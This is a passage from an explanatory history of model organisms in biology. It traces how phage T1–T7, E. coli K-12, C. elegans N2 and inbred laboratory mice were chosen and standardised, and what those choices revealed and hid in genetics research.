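Most phage researchers in the early 1940s used viruses and bacteria they had isolated themselves. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993), this made it almost impossible to build up comparable results. In 1944 Delbrück therefore negotiated an agreement, which became known as the phage treaty, to concentrate on seven phages that infect *E. coli* strain B, named T1 to T7.

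The group wanted to know how one phage that enters a cell can produce some 200 more in half an hour. Suppose one laboratory counts 200 new phages after thirty minutes and another counts 100 after twenty. If they use different viruses, both counts may be right. If they use the same virus on the same host, either someone made a mistake or the conditions differ in some way that matters, and the laboratories have a reason to find out which. The treaty also spared newcomers the work of finding and describing their own material, as the free exchange of flies had done.

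Delbrück spread the group's methods through a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island. The course ran for 26 years from 1945, and more than 400 students attended. The first applicants had to pass a test that included multiplying and dividing large numbers. At least 30 of the roughly 130 people who took the first ten courses became recognized phage researchers or bacterial geneticists.

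The seven viruses were less varied than their number suggests, because T2, T4 and T6 turned out to be close relatives, as did T3 and T7. Their relatedness was useful for some purposes, since related phages can exchange genes when they infect the same cell. Researchers also came to know each virus very well because they concentrated on so few. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase labelled the DNA and protein of T2 with different radioactive elements and found that mainly the DNA entered the bacterium. Their experiment relied on years of measurements of how T2 attached to its host and multiplied.

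### Bacteria that exchange genes

Biologists had long regarded bacteria as exceptional organisms without genes, nuclei or sex, according to Lederberg and Tatum's *Sex in Bacteria* (1953). A bacterium reproduces by dividing in two, and if it never combines its genes with another's, geneticists cannot cross strains or map their genes as Sturtevant did with flies. Encouraged by Luria and Delbrück's evidence of mutation, Joshua Lederberg, a medical student at Columbia, decided in 1945 to look for crossing in bacteria. His first strain was sterile, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Development of Bacterial Genetics*. He then wrote to Tatum, who was moving to Yale and invited him to work there.

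In 1946 Lederberg mixed two of Tatum's K-12 mutants. One could not make biotin or the amino acid methionine, and the other could not make the amino acids threonine or proline. Neither could grow alone on a medium that lacked all four nutrients, but the mixture produced about one colony per ten million cells, according to Rockefeller University's *Joshua Lederberg, 1958 Prize in Physiology or Medicine*. Each colony came from a cell with working versions of the genes needed to make all four nutrients.

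Lederberg used double mutants because a single mutation sometimes reverses itself. If each of two mutations reverses in one cell in ten million, both will reverse in only one in a hundred trillion, far too rarely to explain the colonies. He also gave one parent resistance to phage T1, which did not affect growth on the medium. Only some of the new colonies were resistant, and the proportion depended on which parent had carried the resistance. The cells had evidently inherited different combinations of their parents' genes.

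When Lederberg and Tatum presented the work that summer, the French microbiologist André Lwoff objected that the two mutants might be feeding each other, each releasing nutrients the other lacked, without exchanging genes. Lederberg thought the T1 results already answered this, but another scientist, Max Zelle, helped him isolate single cells under the microscope and settle the matter.

Lederberg later estimated that only one in twenty randomly chosen strains of *E. coli* would have given a positive result. Strain B, which Delbrück and others wanted as the standard, would have failed. K-12 worked because it carried the F plasmid, a small circle of DNA separate from the chromosome, with genes that let a cell pass DNA to a neighbour.

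This is unusually good evidence that the choice of strain let biologists study a new question, because someone has tested the alternatives. It is less clear how long the discovery would otherwise have taken. Lederberg thought biologists would have found gene exchange by the 1950s or 1960s anyway, while studying how drug resistance spreads among bacteria.

### The virus that did not kill

Some phages insert their DNA into the host bacterium's chromosome instead of killing the cell at once. In this condition, called lysogeny, the viral DNA stays inactive while the cell copies it at each division. Occasionally it becomes active in a descendant, which then bursts and releases new phages.

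From the 1920s, several researchers reported healthy cultures that kept producing phage. A simpler explanation than lysogeny was that a few free viruses were contaminating the cultures and infecting a few vulnerable cells in each generation. Experiments with T1 to T7 could not help settle the question because these phages always kill the cells in which they multiply. Delbrück was among those who doubted that lysogeny was real. In 1943, he and Luria had looked for virus in their resistant strains, found none and classified the strains as non-lysogenic.

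Lwoff and Antoinette Gutmann settled the question at the Institut Pasteur in 1950 with another species, *Bacillus megaterium*, whose cells are large enough to handle individually. They placed one bacterium in a droplet under the microscope and moved its descendants to fresh droplets as it divided. The cells divided many times with no free virus in the liquid, yet their descendants could still produce it, so contamination could not explain the virus. Occasionally a cell burst and the droplet filled with phages. Lwoff and other colleagues then found that ultraviolet light could make almost all the cells in a culture burst.

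At about the same time, Esther Lederberg, a microbiologist at the University of Wisconsin, discovered a dormant virus in K-12 itself and named it lambda. A cell that carries lambda is immune to infection by it, so an ordinary K-12 culture showed no sign of the virus. She noticed it when she mixed ordinary K-12 with a derivative that had lost lambda, and the virus killed patches of the vulnerable cells. Laboratories had by then kept K-12 for nearly thirty years, and Clifton mentions that Stanford had used it for many of its own phage studies.

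The treaty was only partly to blame for the neglect of lysogeny. Doubts about lysogeny predated the treaty, and it was reasonable to suspect contamination until somebody watched single cells. But the agreement ensured that the most active group in the field worked with viruses that could never have given them evidence of lysogeny. The delay after 1944 was only about six years, largely because Lwoff was not bound by the group's choices and studied a different bacterium. Lambda later became a standard virus too, and biologists used it to work out how a cell keeps genes switched off.

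### What is true of the elephant

The French biologist Jacques Monod is famous for claiming that what is true of *E. coli* is true of the elephant. In 1961 he and François Jacob called this, with some irony, a well-known axiom. The Dutch microbiologist Albert Kluyver had made a similar remark about elephants and another bacterium in the 1920s. Many biologists took the idea seriously enough to expect all organisms to share the basic machinery of *E. coli*.

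Cells build proteins by reading DNA three letters at a time, with most triplets standing for one of twenty amino acids. In 1961, Francis Crick and colleagues found evidence for triplets using both standard strains of *E. coli*, B and K-12. Phage T4 with a damaged *rII* gene grows on B but not on K-12 that carries phage lambda, so they could use K-12 to detect the rare phages in which the gene worked again. A mutation that added one letter to the gene usually destroyed its function, and so did two such mutations together. Three together often restored it, because the cell then read the rest of the gene in the correct triplets.

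Biochemists worked out the meanings of the triplets largely with extracts of *E. coli*. *The unexhausted potential of E. coli* lists the code and the copying of DNA among several basic processes first understood in this species. In 1967 Marshall Nirenberg's group compared the code in *E. coli*, a toad and a guinea pig and found it nearly identical. The code differs slightly in some cases, including in human mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply most of its energy.

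In *E. coli*, the order of letters in a gene generally matches the order of amino acids in its protein from beginning to end, so biologists were surprised in 1977 when the groups of Phillip Sharp and Richard Roberts found that a virus of human cells had genes in separate pieces. The cell copies the whole stretch into RNA, cuts out the intervening sequences, or introns, and joins the rest. Most human genes turned out to have introns too. *E. coli* could translate the human code but could not remove introns, so researchers who wanted it to make human insulin had to supply a version of the gene without them.

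*E. coli* and its viruses were not quite as simple as they seemed. In 1984 Marlene Belfort's group reported an intron in a gene of phage T4, which researchers had studied for forty years without noticing that the gene was split. T4 removes this intron by a different mechanism from the one human cells use for most of theirs.

Research on *E. coli* explained only part of how animals regulate their genes. Jacob and Monod showed that the bacterium makes a protein that blocks the genes for digesting lactose until the sugar is available. Animals also control genes with proteins that attach to particular stretches of DNA. But animal cells wrap their DNA around other proteins, which tend to keep genes inactive, and often switch a gene on from a site many thousands of letters away. Biologists could learn little from the lactose system about how these arrangements work or how they direct an embryo's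 development.

Assumptions drawn from larger organisms could also mislead *E. coli* researchers. Lederberg assumed that mating bacteria merged their whole genomes, as egg and sperm do, and his gene maps became so complicated that James Watson wrote of their "rabbinical complexity". According to the National Library of Medicine, the difficulties remained until 1952, when William Hayes reported that one cell acts as a donor and passes only part of its genes to the other. Jacob and Élie Wollman later showed that the chromosome enters gradually, with the whole transfer taking about 100 minutes.

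Monod's claim that what is true of E. coli is true of elephants held up better for the genetic code than for gene regulation. The code has barely changed since bacteria and animals had a common ancestor, plausibly because any change to it would alter thousands of proteins at once, whereas regulation can change one gene at a time. Biologists mostly gave this explanation in hindsight. In 1961 they had no reliable way to tell which findings would extend to elephants without studying animals.

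### K-12 and other *E. coli*

Findings about K-12 do not always hold for other strains of *E. coli*. In 2002 Rodney Welch and colleagues compared K-12's genome with those of a strain that infects the urinary tract and one that causes food poisoning. Only 39 per cent of the different proteins encoded by the three genomes occurred in all of them. In 2009 Marie Touchon and colleagues compared twenty genomes, including those of harmless strains, and found about 18,000 families of genes, of which only about 2,000 were present in every strain. The usual version of K-12 has about 4,300 genes, so it contains at most about a quarter of those families.

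K-12 has also changed in the laboratory, as the standard worm later did. Browning, Hobman and Busby (2023), in *Laboratory strains of Escherichia coli K-12*, sequenced two of the oldest surviving cultures, both labelled wild type. Both still carried lambda and the F plasmid, but both had mutations in basic cell machinery. In one culture and its widely used descendants, a protein that helps the cell find the beginnings of genes is altered at a position where changes are known to affect how active several genes are, including those for using lactose.

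Neither culture can make the O antigen, a coat of sugar chains on the surface of most wild *E. coli*. K-12 also cannot establish itself in the human gut, which makes it safer for genetic engineering but a poor choice for studying how *E. coli* lives there. Browning and colleagues suspect that microbiologists unintentionally favoured some of these mutations because they made experiments easier. Losing the O antigen, for example, makes it easier to put new DNA into the cell. But they cannot date most of the mutations, and some may be unrelated to laboratory life.

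Repeating a K-12 experiment in strain B is a weaker check than it appears. The two strains came from different continents, but researchers who compared their genomes in 2009 found them closely related, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Genomes of Two Popular Research Strains of E. coli Sequenced*. *The Odyssey of the Ancestral Escherich Strain through Culture Collections* notes that the first *E. coli* isolated, which Theodor Escherich collected in Munich in 1885, is also a close relative of K-12. A biologist testing whether a finding holds across the species needs strains from its more distant branches.

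## The worm C. elegans: what a complete description of one animal made possible

Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist in Cambridge, England, chose *C. elegans* by writing down what he needed and then looking for an animal that matched. Morgan, by contrast, had taken up the fly to look for something other than genes, and Tatum had used K-12 because it was already in his laboratory. By 1998 Brenner and his successors had traced the origin of every cell in the worm, mapped the connections between its nerve cells and sequenced nearly all of its DNA. Biologists could then spot very small abnormalities in mutants by comparing them with these descriptions. The descriptions explained less about behaviour than Brenner had hoped, and they applied to a strain that had changed in the laboratory.

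### Choosing an animal to order

In June 1963 Brenner told Max Perutz, the head of his laboratory, that biologists had solved or would soon solve nearly all the classical problems of molecular biology. He wanted to move on to development and the nervous system. De Chadarevian (1998), in *Of Worms and Programmes*, reports that officials at the Medical Research Council, which funded the laboratory, feared he was leaving molecular biology behind. He followed with a formal proposal in October, parts of which are reprinted in the Hobert Lab's *Worm History*. The animal he chose had to breed quickly, grow easily, suit genetic analysis and be small enough to handle in large numbers, like a microbe. It also had to have few enough cells for researchers to study them all.

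These requirements ruled out most candidates. The fruit fly has about 100,000 nerve cells, too many to map, and the slime mould *Dictyostelium* has none. Ankeny (2001) writes that Brenner also considered single-celled organisms such as *Tetrahymena*, but wanted a representative organism that he could study at several levels at once. The 1963 proposal named a roundworm, *Caenorhabditis briggsae*. According to de Chadarevian, Brenner tested around sixty roundworm species, some from his own backyard, before settling on *C. elegans*, a relative of *C. briggsae*.

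Only an electron microscope can show the connections between nerve cells, and its field of view is tiny, so Brenner needed an animal about a millimetre long whose cells showed up clearly. *C. elegans* nearly failed this test. Emmons (2015), in *The beginning of connectomics*, recounts that the first images were poor because the technician, Nichol Thomson, had happened to slice a dormant larva with a tough skin. Brenner asked him to try again with an adult. Brenner had not foreseen the advantages of the worm's transparent body and small genome, which became two of its most useful features.

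### The 1974 genetics

Most *C. elegans* are hermaphrodites, which make both eggs and sperm and fertilize themselves. Each generation of self-fertilization halves the proportion of genes with two differing copies, so less than one per cent of the original proportion remains after seven generations, which take less than four weeks. Mice need about twenty generations of brother-sister mating to become as uniform. Ankeny points out that Brenner therefore obtained a uniform animal mainly by choosing well, without the years of breeding that Bridges had done with the fly.

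*The Genetics of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Brenner, 1974) describes soaking worms in a chemical that causes mutations. Their offspring usually had only one copy of any new mutation, but when these worms fertilized themselves, a quarter of the next generation had two copies and showed the effect. Nearly paralysed mutants could still reproduce because they did not need a mate. The rare males allowed Brenner to cross strains and map genes. He characterized about 300 mutants in about 100 genes, most of which affected movement. All 21 mutants that twitched had mutations in the same gene, *unc-22*, which suggested that he had found every gene that readily produces this defect.

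Brenner also estimated how many genes the worm cannot live without. Of 74 offspring of treated worms, 20 carried a lethal mutation on an X chromosome. Each offspring had two X chromosomes, so if *p* is the chance of a lethal mutation on one of them, (1 − *p*)² = 54/74, and *p* is about 0.15. He had calculated from the visible mutants that the treatment mutated an average gene about five times in 10,000. Dividing 0.15 by 0.0005 gives 300 essential genes on the X, or about 2,000 on all six chromosomes. The worm had enough DNA for at least ten times as many genes. Sequencing the genome later revealed about 19,000 protein-coding genes, most of which a worm can lose without dying in the laboratory.

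### Every cell, every connection, every letter

In his 1963 proposal, Brenner repeated the published belief that a young worm grows without adding cells, apart from those that make eggs and sperm. John Sulston, from his group, disproved this by watching cells divide in living larvae. In *Post-embryonic Cell Lineages of the Nematode, Caenorhabditis elegans*, Sulston and Horvitz (1977) counted about 550 nuclei outside the reproductive organs at hatching and about 810 in the adult hermaphrodite. The divisions followed essentially the same pattern in every worm.

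Tracing the embryo was harder and took Sulston 18 months at the microscope, according to Dolgin in *C. elegans cell lineage, circa 1981*. Videotape could not resolve the later divisions, so he watched directly and sketched the nuclei, using colours to record their depth. He could remember only a few cells at a time, but embryos of the same age looked so alike that he could find the same cells in another embryo and continue. In *The Embryonic Cell Lineage of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (1983), Sulston, Schierenberg and colleagues reported that the embryo makes 671 cells, of which 113 die on schedule in the hermaphrodite. Biologists now knew the ancestry of each of the adult hermaphrodite's 959 body cells.

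To make the wiring diagram, Thomson cut worms into very thin slices, and John White and Eileen Southgate followed each nerve cell from one photograph to the next. White first spent years building a computer system for the job, but the machine had only 64 kilobytes of memory, so they ended up numbering the cells on large prints with coloured pens. The project took 15 years, and the 1986 paper ran to 340 pages. It covered 302 nerve cells, with about 5,000 chemical connections between them, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 electrical junctions. No single series of slices covered the whole animal, so the published diagram combined several worms. Later work with fluorescent labels found only one tracing error. The diagram did not cover the male, and Emmons's laboratory did not publish the wiring of the male tail until 2012.

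Sulston next mapped the worm's genome. He and his colleagues copied overlapping fragments of its DNA in microbes and compared them to work out their order. British and American teams used this map to sequence the DNA, and in 1998 *C. elegans* became the first multicellular organism with a nearly complete genome sequence.

### From a genetic programme to a shared catalogue

De Chadarevian shows that Brenner expected genes to control development through a logical programme, much as software controls a computer. He hoped to discover the programme's rules by studying mutants, and had not set out to make a catalogue. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent objected that a regular process need not follow a programme. A forest grows back in predictable stages, for example, although no plant's genome contains instructions for the sequence.

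The lineage supported Stent. Some nerve cells were sisters of muscle cells, and matching cells on the left and right of the head often had different ancestries. Sulston and colleagues called the lineage "a piece of frozen evolution". In 1984 Brenner conceded that hardly any rule for the worm's development was shorter than a description of what happened. He still thought genes would explain the animal, but through the chemistry of its cells.

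The plan to explain behaviour changed too. Brenner had meant to find mutants that moved abnormally and look for the fault in their nervous systems. His group examined about 30 and found clear wiring faults in a few. Worms with a damaged *unc-5* gene, for example, lacked the nerve cord along the back. But nobody could tell what *unc-5* did until biologists learned to isolate genes and identify their proteins. The gene belongs to a signalling system that also guides growing nerve cells in vertebrates. Brenner had also expected to find many genes for molecular labels by which nerve cells recognize their partners, but mutants in such genes have been scarce.

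Ankeny concludes that biologists must describe an organism extensively before they can develop specific hypotheses about it. The worm is a good example, but the fly suggests the description need not be complete. Nüsslein-Volhard and Wieschaus found the segmentation genes by looking at the hooks on a larva's skin, without knowing the ancestry of every cell.

The worms were so alike that a researcher in one laboratory could find a cell named in another, which made the descriptions easy to share. Brenner divided the animal among his colleagues, giving one the gut and another the muscles, which limited competition. Many visitors to his laboratory later set up their own worm laboratories, especially in the United States. They exchanged unpublished results through a newsletter, the *Worm Breeder's Gazette*, started by a former phage researcher, and a stock centre distributed mutants. Unlike flies,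 worms survive freezing, so the centre could store strains without feeding them.

This arrangement depended on long-term funding. Brenner said the project would have come to nothing without people who had no short-term commitments. The arrangement also kept worm researchers somewhat apart from other biologists. De Chadarevian observes that people studying different parts of the worm had more contact with one another than did people studying the same problem in worms and in mice.

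### Three discoveries

The lineage showed exactly which 131 cells die as every hermaphrodite develops. Hilary Ellis and Robert Horvitz looked for the genes responsible, using worms with a mutation that leaves dead cells visible for longer. They searched for mutants with no dead cells, and in 1986 reported that the cells that normally die survived in worms without a working *ced-3* gene. In 1993 Horvitz's group found that the *ced-3* protein resembled a human enzyme that cuts other proteins. Researchers later found that related enzymes carry out cell death in humans.

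Pathologists had described this kind of cell death in mammals by 1972, and cancer researchers had found a human gene, *BCL2*, that prevents it, so biologists would probably have worked out much of the process without the worm. The lineage still gave Ellis and Horvitz a big advantage, because they could count the cells that should have died and check whether they had.

The discovery of microRNAs, short RNA molecules that reduce the output of particular genes, owed even more to the lineage. Horvitz and Sulston (1980), in *Isolation and Genetic Characterization of Cell-Lineage Mutants of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, described 24 mutants with extra or missing cell divisions. In worms lacking the gene *lin-4*, some cells repeat divisions from an earlier larval stage. Victor Ambros's group isolated the gene in 1993 and found that it made no protein, only an RNA about 22 letters long. The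 sequence partly matched several sites in the RNA copy of another gene, *lin-14*. Gary Ruvkun's group showed that *lin-4* lowers the amount of *lin-14* protein through these sites. Many biologists thought this might be peculiar to worms until 2000, when Ruvkun's group found a second worm microRNA, *let-7*, in humans and many other animals.

The discovery of RNA interference, in which double-stranded RNA silences a matching gene, depended less on the cell lineage. Researchers had been injecting worms with single strands of RNA designed to block a gene, and were puzzled that strands meant as harmless controls worked too. In 1998 Andrew Fire, Craig Mello and colleagues tested RNA matching *unc-22*, the gene mutated in Brenner's twitching worms. Either strand alone had little effect, but the two paired made the offspring twitch. A few molecules per cell were enough, so each could not simply be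 blocking one of the gene's messenger RNAs. The earlier single-strand preparations had probably worked because they accidentally contained some double-stranded RNA.

Botanists had already seen unexplained gene silencing in petunias, but the worm gave researchers a quick test with an obvious result. Gene silencing then made other species easier to study. Irion and Nüsslein-Volhard note that researchers could now silence genes in the flour beetle *Tribolium*, which had no collection of mutants comparable to the fly's.

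### The standard worm and the wild worm

Nearly all worm laboratories use a strain called N2. Its ancestor came from Bristol, England, in about 1951, and Ellsworth Dougherty kept its descendants in California before sending some to Brenner. Brenner's laboratory first froze N2 in the late 1960s, after hundreds of generations in captivity.

Most wild worms gather in clumps at the edge of a patch of bacteria, whereas worms of the laboratory strain N2 spread out and feed alone. In 1998 Mario de Bono and Cornelia Bargmann traced the difference to *npr-1*, a gene for a receptor that detects neuropeptides, which nerve cells use as signals. The solitary and social versions of the receptor differ by a single amino acid. When de Bono and Bargmann put the N2 version of the gene into a social strain, the worms fed alone.

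They took this for natural variation because a few other strains in the collection also fed alone, but those strains were probably stray N2 worms. A sister stock that separated from N2 in Dougherty's laboratory in the late 1950s provided better evidence. It still had the social version, so N2's version must have arisen after the split. *Role of Pleiotropy in the Evolution of a Cryptic Developmental Variation* uses the same comparison to date a mutation in another gene, *nath-10*, to between 1957 and about 1968.

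The *npr-1* mutation affects much more than feeding, including how worms respond to oxygen. Worms with the ancestral version of the gene avoid oxygen at the level found in air, and clumping reduces their exposure to it. N2 worms with plenty of food largely ignore differences in oxygen level, so someone who studied only N2 would underestimate how strongly oxygen affects the species.

The mutation may have spread for reasons other than solitary feeding. Zhao, Long and colleagues (2018) found in *Changes to social feeding behaviors are not sufficient for fitness gains* that N2's versions of *npr-1* and another gene, *glb-5*, gave worms a large reproductive advantage in the laboratory. The advantage remained when the researchers changed the conditions so that social and solitary worms behaved alike. N2 worms also matured faster, which would help in a dish where food never runs out.

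The mutation can also mislead geneticists who cross N2 with a wild Hawaiian strain to find the causes of natural differences. *A Variant in the Neuropeptide Receptor npr-1 is a Major Determinant* reports that *npr-1* strongly influences growth and physiology in such crosses, so some of the differences arose in the laboratory. According to *Experimental Evolution with Caenorhabditis Nematodes*, N2 has more offspring and a lower tolerance of alcohol than over 200 wild strains. Researchers can address this problem by repeating an N2 experiment in several of those strains.

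For decades few biologists asked how the worm lived outdoors. They usually called it a soil nematode, but when researchers began sampling systematically in the 2000s, they found thriving populations mainly in rotting fruit and other decaying plants. In 2011 Marie-Anne Félix and colleagues described the first virus known to infect *C. elegans* naturally, in a worm from a rotting apple near Paris. Biologists could then study how the worm uses RNA interference against a natural virus, 13 years after Fire and Mello's experiment. The delay was due to neglect, since nothing about the animal had prevented an earlier search.

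### What a fixed lineage hides

C. elegans is a poor subject for studying how tissues repair themselves, because each of its cells has a predictable fate. When Sulston and colleagues killed embryonic cells with a laser, they never saw other cells replace them. The adult's body cells also no longer divide. Biologists who want to know how an animal regrows a limb or renews its skin need another species, such as the axolotl.

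The fixed lineage also made it harder to see cells influencing one another. If a cell has the same neighbours in every embryo, it will develop the same way whether it follows its ancestry or responds to signals from those neighbours. Sulston and colleagues found a few cases of signalling but concluded that ancestry played an important part. In 1987 James Priess and Nichol Thomson swapped two cells in the early embryo. The embryos developed normally, so each cell must have taken on the role of its new position. Researchers had to disturb the embryo to learn that its cells evidently signal more than the regular lineage suggests.

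### Why the wiring diagram did not explain behaviour

The diagram was most useful for explaining simple movements. It showed one set of nerve cells suited to driving the worm forward and another suited to driving it backward. Martin Chalfie and Sulston picked out likely touch sensors from their position and structure. When they killed these cells with a laser, the worm stopped responding to a gentle stroke with an eyebrow hair. The touch cells in the head connected to the circuit for moving backward and those in the tail to the circuit for moving forward, which explained how the worm moves away from a touch.

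Most behaviour depends on nerve cells in the head, but Emmons reports that no clear circuits were apparent there. These cells are so densely connected that a signal could pass from almost any one to almost any other in a few steps. Electron micrographs also do not show whether a connection excites or inhibits the next cell, or which hormones carry signals between cells with no direct connection. Researchers could have filled some of these gaps by recording electrical activity, but the worm's small size, which had made the diagram possible, also meant that its nerve cells were too small for the usual methods.

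Brenner's interests also narrowed the research. When Horvitz suggested studying learning and memory, Brenner replied that he did not think worms learned anything. But worms do learn; a worm can remember the temperature and saltiness of a place where it found food and look for similar conditions later. A diagram pooled from several worms shows what they have in common, so it could not reveal what one worm had learned.

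Researchers can now activate a nerve cell with light and watch others respond, using proteins that glow when a cell is active. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues did this for 23,433 pairs of nerve cells in the heads of immobilized worms. The signals often differed from the predictions of a model based on the wiring, partly because some unconnected cells communicated through neuropeptides. The measured responses also predicted the worm's spontaneous brain activity better than the anatomy did. Sophie Dvali and colleagues later used these measurements to group nerve cells by how they signalled to one another. The groups mostly differed from those in the wiring diagram, except in the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, whose nerve cells are almost isolated from the rest.

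## The laboratory mouse: how inbred strains became a product

Morgan's group gave its flies away, but from 1933 the Jackson Laboratory in Bar Harbor, Maine, sold inbred mice to biologists from a catalogue at ten cents each. The geneticist Clarence Cook Little had founded the laboratory to study heredity and cancer. He argued that cancer was largely hereditary and promoted uniform mice as the way to find out how it was inherited. Within a few years, his own staff used those mice to help show that breast cancer in mice depended heavily on something outside the chromosomes, which turned out to be a virus in the mother's milk. The historian Karen Rader's *Making Mice* (2018) follows the mouse from the hobbyists who bred it as a pet to the federal agencies that later paid for it.

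### From pets to inbred strains

When biologists rediscovered Mendel's laws in 1900, all the evidence came from plants. To test the laws in mammals, they needed animals with obvious inherited differences, but wild mice look much alike. Mouse fanciers, who bred mice as a hobby, already had lines with unusual coats. According to *The Origin of Mice in Genetic Research*, a section of Silver's textbook, the French geneticist Lucien Cuénot used such mice to show that coat colours followed Mendel's rules. He published his first results in 1902, the year William Castle brought fancy mice into his laboratory at Harvard.

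One important supplier, Abbie Lathrop, bred and sold mice in Granby, Massachusetts, from about 1900 until her death in 1918. She also ran experiments with Castle and Little, and The Jackson Laboratory credits her as one of the first to link hormones with susceptibility to cancer. Many inbred strains descend from her colonies. Little mated two females from her stock, numbers 57 and 58, with male 52. The descendants of female 57 became the black strain C57BL, and its substrain C57BL/6 is now the most widely used laboratory mouse.

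Fancy mice had ancestors from both Europe and Asia, so the strains bred from them mix several subspecies. *Mouse Crosses and Standard Strains*, another section of Silver's book, points out that these strains therefore match no animal in nature. The mixture matters little to someone studying one gene, but gene versions that never occur together in the wild could distort traits that depend on many genes.

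Little began mating brothers with sisters in 1909, while he was a student of Castle's. He wanted to maintain a stock with three coat-colour mutations, dilute, brown and non-agouti, whose initials gave the first inbred mouse strain its name, DBA. In the tribute *Origins and History of Mouse Inbred Strains*, Russell, a geneticist who joined the Jackson Laboratory in 1937, could not establish when Little's interest moved from coat colour to tumours. But by 1916 Little was writing that heredity undoubtedly influenced cancer in mice, and that nobody had yet studied spontaneous tumours in animals uniform enough to show how it worked. His rival Maude Slye recorded cancers through long mouse pedigrees without inbreeding the animals, and the two argued about the results for more than twenty years.

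### What twenty generations of inbreeding do

Suppose the two founders of a strain differ in one gene. One has two copies of version A, and the other has two copies of version a. All their young have one of each. When two of these young mate, on average a quarter of the offspring are AA, a quarter aa and half Aa. If a breeder picks a brother and sister from this generation at random, the chance that both are AA is ¼ × ¼, or 1/16, and the chance that both are aa is the same. The strain therefore has a 1/8 chance of losing one version of the gene at this step. As long as only siblings mate, a lost version cannot come back unless a new mutation recreates it.

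To work out how much variation remains later, trace a mouse's two copies of the gene back one step further. Its parents are brother and sister, so it has only two grandparents. Half the time, its two copies come from different grandparents, and they are then as likely to differ as the two copies in either parent. The rest of the time, both come from the same grandparent. In half of those cases they are duplicates of a single copy and must match, and in the other half they are that grandparent's two copies. If *H*ₙ is the chance that a mouse in generation *n* has two differing copies, then

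*H*ₙ = ½*H*ₙ₋₁ + ¼*H*ₙ₋₂

The first generation of young all have differing copies, so *H*₁ is 1, and *H*₂ is ½. The formula gives the rest:

| Generation | Chance that a mouse has two differing copies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 31% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 20 | 1.3% |
| 30 | 0.15% |
| 40 | 0.02% |

After the first few generations, the share of these genes that still have two versions in an average mouse falls by about 19.1 per cent per generation. At generation 20, the official threshold for an inbred strain, about one in eighty of the genes that differed between the founders still has two versions. This is an average, and a particular strain may have more or fewer, because mice inherit long stretches of chromosome together. By about the sixtieth generation, almost all remaining differences come from new mutations.

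Many attempts at inbreeding fail. A wild mammal carries roughly ten harmful mutations, each masked by a normal copy of the same gene. Mating siblings produces some offspring with two copies of the same mutation, and between the second and eighth generations many of the mice are sickly or sterile. Some early geneticists concluded that inbreeding mice was impossible. Breeders overcome this problem by starting many family lines and continuing with the few that reproduce well. Even then, an inbred mouse tends to be smaller and shorter-lived than a cross between two inbred strains. Researchers who need healthier animals can use the first-generation offspring of such a cross, which are also genetically uniform.

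### The Jackson Laboratory and its catalogue

In 1922 Little became president of the University of Maine, where he continued his mouse research and took on graduate students. The students and the mice moved with him when he became president of the University of Michigan in 1925. In the 1920s he was a central figure in the "Mouse Men of America", an informal group of up to about 100 people who exchanged news and animals. They worked much like the fly geneticists, but on a smaller scale.

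Little found his patrons among Detroit industrialists who spent summers in Maine, including Roscoe Jackson, the president of the Hudson Motor Car Company. In an essay for Cabinet, Rader reports that Jackson valued inbred mice for their possible contribution to a cancer cure but also saw them as a way to make research more like a factory assembly line. When Little fell out with Michigan's trustees, Jackson and his colleagues pledged more than $70,000 a year for three years. The stock market crashed two weeks before the laboratory officially opened in 1929, and the sponsors withdrew almost all their support.

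By 1933 the staff had voted to cut their own salaries and were living partly off the land. They began selling mice to pay for their research. Russell thinks the idea came from John Bittner, one of the staff. Little's first catalogue offered ten stocks and listed each one's standard name, known genes, number of inbred generations and percentage of animals that developed tumours. Buyers paid extra to choose the sex and got a refund if the mice arrived dead.

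Rader argues that the catalogue changed what the laboratory bred for. Little had inbred mice to fix their genes for his own experiments. To attract customers, his staff now also developed strains with predictable cancer rates, including some they were not using themselves. Researchers could easily order strains with high or low tumour rates. About 90 per cent of C3H females developed breast tumours, compared with 13 per cent of CBA females. The lung tumour rate was above 80 per cent in strain A and 8 per cent in strain X.

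Mice breed more slowly than flies and cost far more to keep, and the Jackson Laboratory had lost its patrons, so it could not easily exchange mice for free as the fly group did with flies. Even after it began selling them, mouse geneticists went on trading unusual mutants with one another for decades, while most cancer researchers bought common strains from a supplier.

Distributing the strains also let them diverge genetically. In 1937 the Jackson geneticist William Russell drew a pedigree of all the C57BL colonies he could trace and found ten distinct lines, many of them separated for more than twenty generations. Small defects, such as undersized right eyes, were more common in some lines than in others. But the scattered colonies helped the laboratory restore its strains after a fire killed almost all its mice in Bar Harbor ten years later. Researchers who had received mice from the laboratory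 offered animals for breeding, and the staff chose those most closely related to the ones they had lost.

### How cancer and the mouse shaped each other

In 1925, only a fifth of the articles in the *Journal of Cancer Research* dealt with mice, and just one of them used inbred animals or Little's genetic methods. Little set out to change this. In 1937, when Congress was considering a national cancer programme, he testified that researchers had moved from "slow, unsatisfactory human material" to animals they could breed quickly and control.

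The new National Cancer Institute gave the Jackson Laboratory one of its first grants, a three-year subsidy for producing mice, and the Rockefeller Foundation added $40,000. Production reached 110,000 mice in 1939, and annual sales passed a quarter of a million by 1953. According to Rader, federal policy also promoted the use of these mice in federally funded cancer research. Cancer funding therefore increased both the supply of inbred mice and the demand for them. *Biology of the Laboratory Mouse*, a standard handbook published in 1941, devoted five of its thirteen chapters to cancer and only two to other kinds of genetics.

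Rader concludes that the mouse's suitability for research was engineered, while biologists usually attribute it to the animal's nature, because mice are small mammals that give birth three weeks after mating and develop many human diseases, including cancer. These explanations are more compatible than Rader's contrast suggests. Breeders could produce a strain in which nine in ten females developed breast tumours only because mice were already prone to them and bred fast enough for twenty generations to take a few years.

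Tumour research also led to the discovery of genes that affect whether a body accepts a transplant. Researchers often studied a tumour by transplanting pieces of it into other mice. In mice of mixed ancestry, some transplants grew and others did not, for no visible reason. With inbred strains, a tumour generally grew in mice of its own strain and failed in many others. Little and the pathologist Ernest Tyzzer studied how this difference was inherited as early as 1916. The Cancer Research Institute's *Birth of the Lab Mouse* recounts how George Snell and Peter Gorer identified the main group of genes responsible, now called the major histocompatibility complex, in the 1940s. These genes help the immune system distinguish the body's own cells from foreign or infected ones, and doctors consider their human counterparts when matching organ donors with patients.

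### The factor in milk

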